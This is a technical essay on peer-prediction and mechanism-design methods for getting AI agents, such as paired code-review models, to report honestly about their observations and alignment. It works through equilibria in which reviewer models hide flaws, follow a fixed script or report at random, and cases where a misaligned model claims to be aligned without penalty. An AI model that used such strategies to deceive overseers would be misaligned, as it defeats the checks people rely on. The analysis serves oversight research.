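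A perfectly rational agent would notice the lost point, but an agent that learned by trial and error would have trouble doing so. Even if it could compare the two scores on every round, it would need about 36,000 rounds before the average loss was twice its standard error. So although Pratt and colleagues show that suitable payments exist even when the dependence is slight, those payments may be too large to use.

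In auctions, too, the variance of the side bets grows without limit as bidders' beliefs approach independence (Neeman 2004, *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*). Bidders who dislike risk, or can't afford a large loss, won't take such bets. Large bets on other people's reports also make a scheme more vulnerable to collusion, since bidders can profit by coordinating their reports.

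### Asking what the peer believes

Two types of an agent may agree about what the peer wants but differ about what the peer believes. Suppose both types think the peer is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. One type has completed several tasks while the peer watched, and expects the peer to give 0.9 to the statement "you are reliable". The other has no such record and expects 0.5. Both types would give the same answer to a question about the peer's preferences, so the belief gap for that question is zero.

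The designer can instead ask the agent what probability the peer will give to that statement, and subtract the squared error from the agent's reward. If one type expects 0.9 and another expects 0.5, a type that gives the other's answer loses (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 more on average than if it answered truthfully. This holds even if 0.9 is only the agent's average guess, because its uncertainty adds the same penalty to every answer. With M = 1, the score scale would have to be at least 1/0.16 = 6.25. The designer also has to ask the peer for its probability and give the peer a reason to answer truthfully.

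The peer reward of Bergemann and colleagues already allows for this, because a peer's type includes the peer's own beliefs. It treats a peer that answers 0.9 and a peer that answers 0.5 as separate types. If the agent is certain which one it faces, its belief is (1, 0) in one case and (0, 1) in the other, so the gap is 2 instead of 0.16, the squared difference between 0.9 and 0.5. A larger gap lets the designer use a smaller score scale. However, an agent that forecasts 0.9 when the peer says 0.89 may be scored as completely wrong, while its squared error would be 0.0001.

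*Betting on Others' Bets* (Gizatulina, 2014) applies the idea to participation fees. In Crémer and McLean's scheme, a participant's fee depends on the values that others report. Gizatulina makes it also depend on which fee schedules the others choose. These choices reveal the others' beliefs, so the participant is in effect betting on those beliefs. This can work when beliefs about values violate convex independence but beliefs about beliefs satisfy it.

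With more than one peer, the designer can also ask an agent for a joint forecast of the peers' types. Suppose two types of an agent both think that each of two peers is aligned with probability 1/2, so asking about each peer separately can't distinguish them. The first type thinks the peers are copies of the same model and will always match, while the second thinks they are independent. Over the four combinations of peer types, the first type's belief is (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) and the second's is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The squared distance between these beliefs is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, so a score on the joint forecast separates the types.

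### When beliefs do not reveal preferences

Neeman objects that all these schemes assume something stronger than correlation. They assume that a seller who knew a bidder's belief would also know its preferences. But beliefs and preferences can be correlated even when two types of bidder share a belief and want different things.

In Neeman's example, two people decide whether to pay for a public good that costs less than 1. A type L person values it at 0 and a type H person values it at 1. Each thinks the other is of the same type with probability 2/3. Their beliefs reveal their values, so side bets can get them to pay for the good whenever at least one of them wants it.

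Neeman then adds a type called LH, which values the good at 0 like an L but has the beliefs of an H. If only one person has the H belief, the mechanism can let that person decide whether to buy the good alone. If both have it, each may or may not want the good, and their values are independent given those beliefs, even though the types are correlated overall. A person who wants the good can then claim to be an LH and hope that the other person pays.

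The same thing can happen with the two models. Suppose a training run is equally likely to go well or badly. After a good run, each model is aligned with probability 0.95, independently of the other, and after a bad run with probability 0.05. To a developer who doesn't know how the run went, the models' alignment looks strongly correlated, because they match about 90% of the time. But the models might know how the run went. If so, after a good run, aligned and misaligned models both give their peer a 0.95 chance of being aligned. A misaligned model can therefore claim to be aligned without lowering its peer score.

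The developer could still try to separate the aligned model from the misaligned one by offering a reward to any model that accepts narrower permissions. This works if the aligned model values broad permissions more, because the developer can then set a reward that only the misaligned model would accept. But a power-seeking misaligned model would probably value broad permissions more, and the aligned model would then accept any reward that the misaligned one would.

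How much this matters depends on the designer's goal. In Neeman's two-person example, the loss shrinks to zero as the LH type becomes rarer, so a designer who cares about average results can ignore a very rare type. A developer looking for misaligned models may not be able to ignore it, since the rare type may be the one it most needs to find. The separation condition is also stricter than Neeman's requirement. An AI agent's type includes its abilities, so two types with the same beliefs and preferences but different abilities also violate the condition.

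Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, call the assumption "beliefs determine preferences" and prove that full extraction is impossible without it. If two bidders have the same belief but one values the object more, that bidder can copy the other's report, expect to pay the same amount, and keep the difference in value.

Heifetz and Neeman also argue that the assumption will usually fail. Suppose a designer is 99% confident in a table of types that satisfies it, and gives a 1% chance to another table, in which two types share a belief but differ in preferences. To allow for both, the designer must include the types from both tables, so the combined table fails. They conclude that in any family of models that allows such mixing and includes at least one failure, the models that satisfy the assumption make up a negligible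 part, just as one edge of a square takes up none of its area. In the universal type space, every belief occurs together with every preference, so the assumption fails there too.

The peer reward requires beliefs to differ enough only between the types that the designer considers possible. A designer can therefore satisfy this condition in the model by leaving out types whose beliefs are too similar to those of other types, but the actual agents may still be of the omitted types.

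### How often separation holds

Other economists dispute that these failures are typical. Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, find that models allowing full extraction are topologically typical even on the universal type space, so an arbitrarily small change can turn any model into one that allows almost full extraction. Gizatulina and Hellwig point out that this result is about the seller's average revenue and applies only where the seller can exclude individual bidders, while their own holds for each type separately and doesn't need exclusion. They also object that Heifetz and Neeman's argument applies only to families of models that are closed under mixing, and that such families are rare if they contain even one failure. *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* more directly defends the assumption that beliefs determine preferences. It shows that the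 assumption is topologically typical in models with finite-dimensional types if agents form beliefs about a rich enough set of things and base them on the information they have.

The two sides can both be right because they use different definitions of "typical". A set can be large in the topological sense and still be negligible by a measure of volume. Heifetz and Neeman note that models in which beliefs determine preferences exist arbitrarily close to any model, and so do models in which they don't. So a designer can't learn from this debate whether their agents pass the test.

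The topological results would be of limited use anyway, because the designer needs to know how large δ is, and these results show only that it is usually positive. A small change that breaks a tie between two beliefs leaves only a small gap. For example, moving one of two equal probabilities by 0.001 makes δ equal to 0.000002, and with M = 1 the score scale would have to be 500,000.

Gizatulina and Hellwig agree with their opponents that full extraction is unlikely in the real world. They think this is because the designer will rarely know the participants' beliefs precisely enough to exploit them.

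## Choosing the question when the designer does not know the agents' beliefs

A designer who doesn't know what each type believes can't use the peer reward, because calculating it requires the belief that goes with each report. The designer can still compare the agents' reports with one another, but has to ask for something other than a type. Economists and computer scientists have developed several ways to do this, mostly for people who rate products, grade essays or answer surveys. Methods that require less knowledge from the designer generally require more from the agents, or need more agents or more tasks.

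### Asking what each agent saw

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) calls its method *peer prediction*. Each rater reports only what she experienced, for example whether she liked a product. As in the peer reward, the designer uses her report to work out a forecast of what another rater will say, then scores that forecast against what the other rater says. The rater never has to state a probability, only to trust the designer's arithmetic and expect the other rater to be honest.

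In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Buyers like a good product 85% of the time and a poor one 45% of the time. A buyer who liked the product should give the next buyer a 71% chance of liking it, and a buyer who disliked it should give 54%. If the designer paid for agreement, a buyer who disliked the product would claim to have liked it, since she thinks the next buyer will probably like it. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects a higher score if she is honest (−0.69) than if she lies (−0.75).

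The method works if different experiences lead to different forecasts, which Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. This is the separation condition applied to what agents have observed. The designer also has to know how common good products are and how often buyers like each kind, and the raters have to agree with these figures. Economists call this a *common prior*, meaning that everyone starts from the same probability distribution and differs only in what they have since learned.

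A designer can estimate the prior from past ratings. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with nine kinds of product, liked by 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of buyers. The designer counts how many past products were of each kind. In their illustration, the chance that a buyer likes a new product starts at 50% and rises to 59% after one favourable report. A developer with a long log of code reviews could similarly count how often the second reviewer said "fine" after each verdict from the first. The log is useful only if past reviewers were mostly honest.

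Raters may misreport when they know something the designer doesn't. Miller and colleagues imagine a reviewer on a grant panel who recognises the other members' names and concludes that 70% of them are economists. The designer's forecast won't account for this, so the reviewer may distort her report to bring the forecast closer to her own. Miller and colleagues propose letting raters report such knowledge too, preferably before they see what they are rating.

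Multiplying the score can also make effort worthwhile. In the two-agent example, a reviewer that never opens the file should assign a 3/4 chance to its colleague having found nothing. Its best report is then H (found nothing), which scores 11/18 on average under the quadratic rule. A reviewer that reads the file and reports honestly scores 5/9 when it finds nothing and 1 when it finds the flaw, or 2/3 on average. Reading the file earns only 1/18 of a point more than guessing. If the effort of reading is equivalent to losing c points, the score must be multiplied by at least 18c to offset that effort.

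Miller and colleagues warn that scaling scores up enough to outweigh a rater's interest in giving a particular report may also make raters work harder than the designer would like.

Their method also allows raters to report one after another, which the two reviewers could not safely do. The designer scores each rater against someone who has yet to report, and updates the forecast with all earlier reports. The last few raters have nobody after them, so the designer keeps their reports secret until all of them have answered, then scores them in a ring. With ten raters, the eighth is scored against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth, and the tenth against the eighth.

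### Asking for a forecast as well

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian Truth Serum* (*Science*, 2004) works without the designer knowing the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and forecasts what share of respondents will give each answer. The respondents must still have a common prior, but the designer can leave them to work out what it implies. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* describes projects that apply the method to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasting.

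Let x̄ₖ be the share of respondents who give answer k, and let ȳₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share. A respondent who answers k and forecasts the shares y earns

ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers j. The first term is the *information score*. It is positive when an answer turns out to be more common than people forecast. The second is the *prediction score*, which is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The weight α sets how much the forecast counts. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use this score with α = 1 to train a language model.

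Suppose 70% of respondents say yes, and everyone predicted that 60% would. Each person who said yes gets an information score of ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154, and each person who said no gets ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.288. Everyone's prediction score is 0.7 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.4/0.3) = −0.022.

| Answer | Information score | Prediction score | Total (α = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.154 | −0.022 | 0.133 |
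| No | −0.288 | −0.022 | −0.309 |

Among 100 people, the 70 who said yes gain about 9.3 points in total, and the 30 who said no lose the same amount. With α = 1 the scores always sum to zero, whatever people report, so the designer never gives out more points than it takes away. But it also can't give the group a higher total score for honesty than for another equilibrium. To do that, the designer has to give the information score the larger weight.

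The example doesn't explain why anyone would answer honestly, and it is a little artificial, since people with different answers would normally make different forecasts. People have a reason to be honest because they treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. A buyer who disliked the product expects 46% of buyers to share her view, but she knows that those who liked it will forecast only 29%. So she expects "disliked" to be more common than the average forecast.

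With the numbers from Miller and colleagues and a very large group of honest buyers, the unhappy buyer expects an information score of 0.146 if she says she disliked the product and −0.190 if she says she liked it, so she does better by being honest even though she expects to be in the minority. A happy buyer expects 0.040 for being honest and −0.341 for lying.

Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, give a more general explanation. The information score measures how much the other respondents' answers improve one person's forecast of yours. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is the same in reverse:

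P(your answer | others' answers) / P(your answer) = P(others' answers | your answer) / P(others' answers).

You are therefore paid as if the logarithmic rule had scored the forecast of the others' answers that your own answer implies. Since that rule is proper, you do best by answering truthfully. The quadratic rule lacks this symmetry. Schoenebeck and Yu construct a case in which paying for the improvement in a quadratic score gives an honest respondent 0.0878 on average, while one who reports the first of three observations as the second gets 0.0990.

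Prelec's proof requires the number of respondents to grow without limit. In a group of three, your own answer is one of the three used to calculate how common it is, so giving an answer makes it look more common. The proof also treats respondents as interchangeable, so it doesn't cover a group in which some are known to be harsher than others.

### Making do with three agents

Witkowski and Parkes adapted the method to small groups in 2012. Their *Robust Bayesian Truth Serum* needs only three respondents but works only for questions with two answers. To score the first respondent, the designer starts with the second respondent's forecast of the share of people who will say yes. The designer raises this forecast if the first respondent says yes and lowers it by the same amount if the first says no, using the largest amount that keeps both possible results between 0 and 1. The designer then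 uses the quadratic rule to score the adjusted forecast against the third respondent's answer, and adds a score for the first respondent's own forecast.

Suppose the second buyer disliked the product and forecasts a 54% chance that another buyer liked it. The adjusted forecast is 100% if the first buyer says she liked it and 7% if she says she didn't. If she did like it, the true chance that the third buyer liked it, given both buyers' experiences, is 59%, which is closer to 100% than to 7%. If she didn't, the true chance is 48%, which is closer to 7%. The quadratic rule favours the forecast closer to the true chance, so she should be honest. She can't see the second buyer's forecast, but honesty is also best if that forecast is 71%.

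A year later, Radanovic and Faltings extended the approach to questions with more than two answers. Under their rule, the designer pays you for your answer only if a peer gives the same one, and divides the payment by the share that the peer forecast for that answer, so you earn less for matching on an answer the peer expected to be common. The unhappy buyer thinks there is a 46% chance that her peer also disliked the product, and a peer who disliked it would have forecast 46%. She therefore expects 0.46/0.46 = 1 from being honest. If she lies, she has a 54% chance of a match, but a peer who liked the product would have forecast 71%, so she expects only about 0.75. The rule works as long as the people who hold an answer forecast a larger share for it than anyone else does.

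Schoenebeck and Yu point out that the small-group versions lost one advantage of the original: the honest equilibrium gives the group a higher payoff than other equilibria. Their two designs restore this advantage, up to a relabelling of the answers. Both use three agents and one question. A *target* and a *source* each give an answer. An *expert* forecasts the target's answer, then hears the source's answer and forecasts the target's answer again.

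The designer rewards the expert for the accuracy of both forecasts under the logarithmic rule. In the first design, the source's reward is the accuracy score of the second forecast minus an amount that the source can't affect. In the second design, the target's reward is the improvement in score from the first forecast to the second. The designer assigns the roles of source and target at random, so both agents have a reason to be honest.

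Suppose that in the first design the expert liked the product and the source did not. The expert starts with a forecast of 71% that the target liked it. If the source is honest, the expert lowers the forecast to 59%, which is correct given both experiences. If the source lies, the expert raises it to 76%, and the source loses 0.076 points on average. The designer needs no prior because the expert makes the forecasts.

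The three agents must share a prior, but they can differ in other ways. A strict reviewer and a lenient one can both take part if each knows the other's habits. The expert can also use context that a designer would miss. Schoenebeck and Yu give the example of a reviewer who likes a paper on an unpopular topic. A designer that forecasts from past reviews of all topics would mispredict her colleagues' opinions, but an expert that has read the paper would account for the topic's unpopularity.

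Having the expert forecast twice is awkward because the source has to answer between the two forecasts. When there are finitely many possible answers, the designer can instead pick one at random and ask the expert, "What would you forecast if the source said this?" The designer scores that forecast only if the source did give that answer. Schoenebeck and Yu also consider replacing the expert with a machine-learning system. In the code review, two models would read the code and a third would only forecast their verdicts.

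### Asking about many tasks instead

Agents that do many similar tasks don't have to forecast anything. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) describes a mechanism that asks two or more agents only for their answers and rewards them based on the statistical relationship between those answers. The agents don't need to share a prior.

The designer divides the tasks into two batches. For each batch, it counts how often each pair of answers occurred, puts the counts in a table, and takes the table's determinant. With two possible answers, the determinant is the product of the two counts on one diagonal minus the product of the two on the other. The payment is the product of the two batches' determinants.

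Consider two reviewers, A and B, that each read sixteen changes, in two batches of eight. If a batch has exactly the average mix from the two-agent example, four changes are sound and each reviewer finds the flaw in two of the other four. Honest reports give this table:

| | B says "fine" | B says "faulty" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A says "fine" | 4 | 2 |
| A says "faulty" | 2 | 0 |

The determinant is 4 × 0 − 2 × 2 = −4. If both batches look like this, each reviewer scores (−4) × (−4) = 16. The reviewers never agree that a change is faulty, but their score is still positive because their answers are related.

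If A says "fine" to everything, the bottom row of the table is empty, the determinant is zero, and A earns nothing. If A hides one of the two flaws it finds in each batch, the determinant is 5 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 and the payment falls to 4. But if A consistently swaps the labels "fine" and "faulty", both determinants change sign and the payment is still 16, the same as for honest reports.

Lying never helps because it cannot increase the size of the determinant used to compute the payment. The probabilities of every pair of observations form a table U, and the probabilities in an agent's rule for turning observations into reports form a table T. The table of reports is T multiplied by U, so its determinant is det(T) × det(U). Because T is a table of probabilities, det(T) lies between −1 and 1, and it equals −1 or 1 only if the agent is honest or merely relabels its answers. Every other rule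 shrinks the expected payment. Two batches are necessary because the product of their determinants has an expected value proportional to det(U)², which is never negative.

This argument doesn't require the other agent to be honest. Kong calls the score *dominantly truthful*. Her follow-up, *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021), defines this as honesty maximising an agent's expected payment whatever the others do, and being strictly better than an uninformative strategy if the others are honest. The designs described so far guarantee only that honesty is an equilibrium.

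In return, the tasks have to look alike before the agents see them, the agents can't communicate, and each agent has to apply the same reporting rule to every task. The last condition may seem implausible for an AI agent that can plan across a whole batch, but recent work reported in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) partly removes it. If the other agents each apply one rule to every task, honesty is still a best response, even among strategies that take all the tasks into account.

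With C possible answers, the score needs at least 2C tasks, so four are enough when the answers are "fine" and "faulty", but the payments are then very noisy. With two tasks in each batch, the two honest reviewers would earn 1 point with probability 1/64 and nothing otherwise. For a reviewer that valued passing the whole set at 1 point, the score scale would have to be at least 64.

The 2026 paper also proves that a scheme needs at least 2C tasks if it uses finitely many tasks, gives unrelated answers an average score of zero, and never rewards an agent for garbling what it saw. If one agent has more possible answers than the other, every such scheme gives that agent an average score of zero. For example, a reviewer that rates code from one to five stars would average zero when scored against a reviewer that says only "fine" or "faulty". The designer can avoid this by giving both agents the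 same set of answers.

With three or more possible answers, the determinant can also be zero when the agents' observations are related. Kong gives an example in which the third row of the table is the average of the first two. Honest work would then score zero on average. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is zero only when the two are independent. But its formula contains logarithms, so no score computed from a fixed number of tasks can equal it on average.

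### Recovering the truth as well as rewarding it

A designer usually wants to know whether the code is faulty, and honest reports don't settle that if most of the reviewers are wrong. Forecasts can help here too. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of reviewers say a change is faulty and the average forecast was 20%. A majority vote would pass the change, but "faulty" is surprisingly popular. This makes sense if the flaw is hard to spot, because reviewers that see it know that most others won't, and reviewers that miss it have no reason to expect anyone to report a flaw.

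Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, note that the surprisingly popular method is guaranteed to work only when there are two possible states of the world. Their own procedure works for any finite number of states. Every agent reports a probability, and a few agents also forecast the average of everyone's probabilities. An earlier version of the paper (2021) shows that with two states, two such forecasts are enough if they come from agents who disagree about the state.

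Let m₁ be the average probability that agents give to "faulty" when the code is faulty, and m₀ the average when it is sound. The agents know these numbers, but the designer doesn't. An agent who thinks the code is faulty with probability μ should forecast that the average will be μm₁ + (1 − μ)m₀.

Suppose one reviewer's probability is 0.8 and it forecasts an average of 0.36, while another's is 0.3 and it forecasts 0.26. The designer has two equations:

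0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀ = 0.36

0.3m₁ + 0.7m₀ = 0.26

The solution is m₁ = 0.4 and m₀ = 0.2. If the actual average is 0.4, the code is faulty, even though the average reviewer thinks it is probably sound. Without the forecasts, the designer couldn't have learned this however many agents they asked, because an average probability of 0.4 could occur whether the code was faulty or sound.

In an experiment where people forecast price ranges for NFTs (digital collectibles), the procedure did better than both majority voting and choosing the surprisingly popular answer. The procedure relies on a large group whose errors mostly average out. Chen and colleagues allow some correlation between agents but warn that this assumption fails if everyone draws on the same few noisy sources. A hundred copies of one language model might well share the same errors, which asking more copies wouldn't remove.

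In a small group, second-order beliefs are not enough to work out what someone who had seen all the agents' evidence would believe. The 2021 version shows that a designer who knew the agents' entire belief hierarchies could work this out. But if the designer asks for only a finite number of levels, however large, two different information structures can produce the same answers.

*Self-resolving prediction markets* collect and combine beliefs in one process. An ordinary prediction market pays people according to how well they forecast an event, once everyone can see what happened. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the event with the final participant's forecast. Agents arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and state their own probability. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability.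 If the last forecast is r, an agent that forecast q after a previous forecast of p earns

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

An agent that raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.25 if the market closes at 0.9, and loses 0.34 if it closes at 0.2. The final agent's forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because that agent has seen every earlier forecast. An agent near the end might still profit by misleading the final agent, so the last few agents get a flat fee. Earlier agents can't sway the final forecast much, since too much independent evidence comes in after them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if the agents share a prior and their evidence is independent given the true answer.

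Such independence is a strong requirement for AI agents that learned from much the same data. If two of them cite the same document, a third may count it twice. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by also rewarding explanations. Experts report in turn to a supervisor, and each earns the amount by which its report improves the supervisor's forecast. An explanation lets later experts work out which evidence is new. Because writing one takes effort, the supervisor has to commit in advance to ignoring any report that lacks an explanation. In the basic version, the designer rewards the supervisor for accuracy, so the designer must eventually learn the answer. The paper also discusses a self-resolving extension for questions whose answers nobody ever learns.

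### Asking what an agent wants

The peer reward of Bergemann and colleagues covers an agent's preferences as well as its information. Some of the other designs can also ask about preferences, with questions such as "Would you rather merge this change?" They can score the answer if agents with different preferences expect different answers from their peers. If preferences don't affect those expectations, none of these scores can reveal an agent's preferences, which is Neeman's objection again.

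The determinant score also works only when honest answers vary from task to task, as they do in Kong's example, a series of questions about which restaurants people like. A misaligned model is misaligned on every task. If it honestly says so each time, its answers never vary and the determinant is zero. To find out about a fixed trait, the designer needs a method that works with a single question.

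These designs also leave the agents' private payoffs in place. Without a table of types, the designer does not know what payoff to subtract, so the scores must be scaled to outweigh an agent's whole stake in the answer. The designer would still need fines or restricted permissions to make the agents obey.

| Design | What each agent reports | What the designer must know | Agents | Tasks | Guarantee | Can it elicit preferences? |
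| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer reward | Its type | Beliefs and payoffs of every type | 2 or more | 1 | Honesty and obedience are an equilibrium | Yes |
| Peer prediction | What it observed | The common prior | 2, or 3 if payments must balance | 1 | Honesty is an equilibrium | Yes, if the prior covers them |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | An answer and a forecast | That agents share a prior | Very many | 1 | Honesty is an equilibrium | Yes |
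| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | One of two answers and a forecast | That agents share a prior | 3 or more | 1 | Honesty is an equilibrium | Yes |
| Source, target and expert | An answer or forecasts, depending on role | That agents share a prior | 3 | 1 | Honesty is an equilibrium and pays the group best, apart from relabelling | Yes |
| Determinant score | An answer to each task | That the tasks are alike | 2 or more | At least twice the number of possible answers | Honesty is best whatever the others do | Only tastes that vary by task |
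| Averages of beliefs | A probability and, from some agents, a forecast of the average | That errors mostly average out | Very many | 1 | Recovers the truth from honest reports | No |
| Self-resolving market | A probability, in turn | That agents share a prior and have independent evidence | Many | 1 | Honesty is an equilibrium | No |

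## Ruling out equilibria in which agents do not tell the truth

Most of the designs so far guarantee only that honesty is one equilibrium. The code review has at least three other equilibria, and in all of them the designer does no better than tossing a coin.

### Three ways for the code review to go wrong

Suppose a reviewer thinks its colleague will report L (found the flaw) with probability q. By the earlier score table, its expected score is 7/9 − 2q/3 if it reports H (found nothing) and 1 − 2q if it reports L. It therefore does better to report L when q is below 1/6 and H when q is above 1/6. When the colleague is honest, q is 1/3 for a reviewer that found nothing and 0 for one that found the flaw, so both do best by telling the truth.

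Now suppose neither reviewer opens the file, and one always reports H while the other always reports L. Call this the fixed script. The reviewer that reports H is sure its colleague will report L, so it earns 1/9 and would earn −1 by switching. The other is sure its colleague will report H, so it earns 1 and would earn 7/9 by switching. Neither has a reason to switch. Because one report is always L, the mechanism always tells both to withhold approval, which is right for only half of the changes.

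In another equilibrium, each reviewer reports L with probability 1/6 whatever it found. Its colleague is then exactly at the threshold, so it is indifferent between the two reports and can randomise too. These random reports earn each reviewer 2/3 on average, the same as honest reviewers earn by reading the file. If reading takes any effort, both reviewers prefer the random reports.

The third equilibrium is worse for the designer than one in which reports are useless. A reviewer that finds the flaw (L) always hides it by reporting H, and a reviewer that finds nothing (H) reports L a quarter of the time. An H reviewer then puts the chance that its colleague reports L at 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 and is indifferent between the two reports. An L reviewer knows its colleague is H, so it puts that chance at 1/4 and prefers to report H.

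| Equilibrium | Average score of each reviewer | Designer's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | 2/3 | 1 |
| Fixed script | 1/9 and 1 | 1/2 |
| Random reports | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Hidden flaws | about 0.65 | about 0.41 |

Scaling up the scores doesn't help, because it multiplies every entry in the score table by the same number. Punishing combinations of reports that honest reviewers could never make doesn't help either. For example, honest reviewers never both report L, so the designer could deduct 10 points when they do. Reporting at random would still be an equilibrium, but the reviewers would report L about 2% of the time instead of 17%, and the designer would end up approving nearly everything.

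The underlying problem is that incentive compatibility only concerns what an agent does when the others are honest. Palfrey and Srivastava (1989), in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, stress this and give a small example of how to fix it. One agent knows which of two situations holds, and the designer wants a different outcome in each. In one situation, the informed agent doesn't care which outcome it gets, so it can always claim that the other situation holds. This hurts a second agent, who has no way to respond. Palfrey and Srivastava give the second agent an extra message that swaps the two outcomes. If the informed agent always makes the same claim, the second agent swaps the outcomes, and the informed agent then wants to change its claim. The amended game still has two equilibria, but both give the right outcomes, even though in one of them the informed agent always lies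 and the second agent always swaps the outcomes back.

### An objection that only pays if others are lying

The same idea works against the fixed script. When each reviewer reports, it also chooses whether to bet against its colleague. A reviewer that bets takes 1 point from its colleague if the colleague reports L and gives it 1 point otherwise. If the colleague is honest, an H reviewer expects to lose 1/3 of a point by betting and an L reviewer expects to lose 1 point, so honest reviewers don't bet. Under the fixed script, the reviewer that always reports H would win every time, so it bets. With a score scale of 1, its colleague then gets 1 − 1 = 0 for reporting L and 7/9 + 1 = 16/9 for reporting H. The colleague therefore switches to H, so the fixed script is no longer an equilibrium.

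Economists turned this into a general condition. A *deception* is a set of rules α, one for each agent, that replace the agents' true types with the types they report, at least one of them false. Let f be the rule the designer wants, and f∘α what happens if the agents follow the deception. The rule satisfies *Bayesian monotonicity* if, for every deception that changes the outcome, there is an agent i of some type t and an alternative rule y such that

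Uᵢ(y∘α | t) > Uᵢ(f∘α | t), and

Uᵢ(f | t′) ≥ Uᵢ(y′ | t′) for every type t′ of that agent,

where Uᵢ is the agent's expected payoff and y′ is y with agent i's own report fixed at the false type αᵢ(t). The first line says the agent would gain by having y replace f if the others are deceiving. The second says that no type of that agent would want y if the others were honest. In the code review, y is the original scheme plus the bet.

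This condition is necessary whatever mechanism the designer uses. Take any mechanism with an equilibrium that produces f, and suppose each agent pretends to be some type and plays what that type would have played. If this is not also an equilibrium, some agent gains by sending a different message. Let y be the rule that results when that agent sends this message and everyone else plays the original equilibrium. No type of that agent would prefer y to f when the others are honest, since otherwise the original equilibrium would not have been one. So y is the objection that the condition requires. If no such objection exists, the deception is also an equilibrium of every such mechanism.

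Serrano and Vohra (2002), in *A Characterization of Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, trace the necessity result to Postlewaite and Schmeidler (1986), in *Implementation in differential information economies*. Palfrey and Srivastava then found sufficient conditions for economies where people trade goods, and showed in 1987 that many attractive rules fail Bayesian monotonicity. Jackson (1991), in *Bayesian Implementation*, closed the remaining gap between the necessary and the sufficient conditions. With three or more agents, and some good like money that each of them wants more of, a designer can find a mechanism whose every equilibrium gives the wanted outcome if and only if the rule satisfies incentive compatibility and Bayesian monotonicity. (A further condition, closure, matters only if the designer would accept any of several rules.)

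Jackson's theorem requires at least three agents, and the code review has only two. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that randomise, a limit Serrano and Vohra note in their own results too. This matters in the code review because adding the bet removes one bad equilibrium but creates another, in which the reviewers randomise. One reviewer always reports H and takes the bet one time in nine, while the other reports L half the time. The first expects to break even on the bet, and the second gets 8/9 from either report, so neither has a reason to change its strategy, even though neither has opened the file.

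### Why it helps to check the code now and then

No bet on reports alone can rule out the equilibrium with random reports. In that equilibrium, every reviewer thinks its colleague will report H with probability 5/6 and L with probability 1/6. This belief, (5/6, 1/6), is halfway between an honest H reviewer's belief, (2/3, 1/3), and an honest L reviewer's, (1, 0). A bet's expected value under it is therefore the average of the bet's expected values under the two honest beliefs. So if both honest types would refuse a bet, a reviewer facing random reports would refuse it too. Such bets can't rule out the equilibrium with hidden flaws either, because the beliefs there, (5/6, 1/6) and (3/4, 1/4), also lie between the honest ones.

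The designer can rule out more equilibria by also using whether the code is sound. The designer can offer each reviewer a bet that wins 10 points if its colleague reports L and the code is sound, and loses 1 point otherwise. An honest colleague never reports L when the code is sound, so an honest reviewer facing one would certainly lose. Under random reports, an H reviewer thinks it has a 2/3 × 1/6 = 1/9 chance of winning, so it expects to gain 10/9 − 8/9 = 2/9 and takes the bet. Under the hidden flaws, it expects to gain 5/6. If the colleague has to cover the bet, a colleague that found no flaws no longer gains by inventing them.

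A designer who can check the code may not need peer scores. They could check one change in a hundred and score each reviewer's implied forecast of soundness (2/3 for H, 0 for L) against the truth. A reviewer who misreported would lose 8/9 of a point on each checked change and gain at most 10/9 per change from the peer score. If scores on the checked changes were multiplied by a little more than 125, honesty would be best whatever the colleague did, and the peer score would add nothing in this example. The bet still has an advantage, because the designer has to check the code only when a reviewer takes the bet, and in the honest equilibrium nobody does.

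The bet relies on honest reviewers being accurate, because an honest colleague that raised false alarms on more than about 14% of sound changes would also make it profitable. As with the bet on reports, ruling out these equilibria doesn't show that the remaining ones are good.

### From a condition to a mechanism

Classical proofs that every equilibrium is good often rely on an *integer game*. Agents report their types, may object, and each name a whole number. If their messages clash in certain ways, the agent with the largest number gets its favourite outcome. Because there is no largest whole number, some agent always wants to name a higher one, so no bad equilibrium can exist where messages clash in these ways. *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) recounts the standard complaint that these games get rid of bad equilibria by having no equilibrium at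 all. The complaint is fair, since two language models asked to name the larger number would each name something, and the theory doesn't predict what.

Chen and colleagues replace the integer game with lotteries and payments, for settings where all the agents know the true state.

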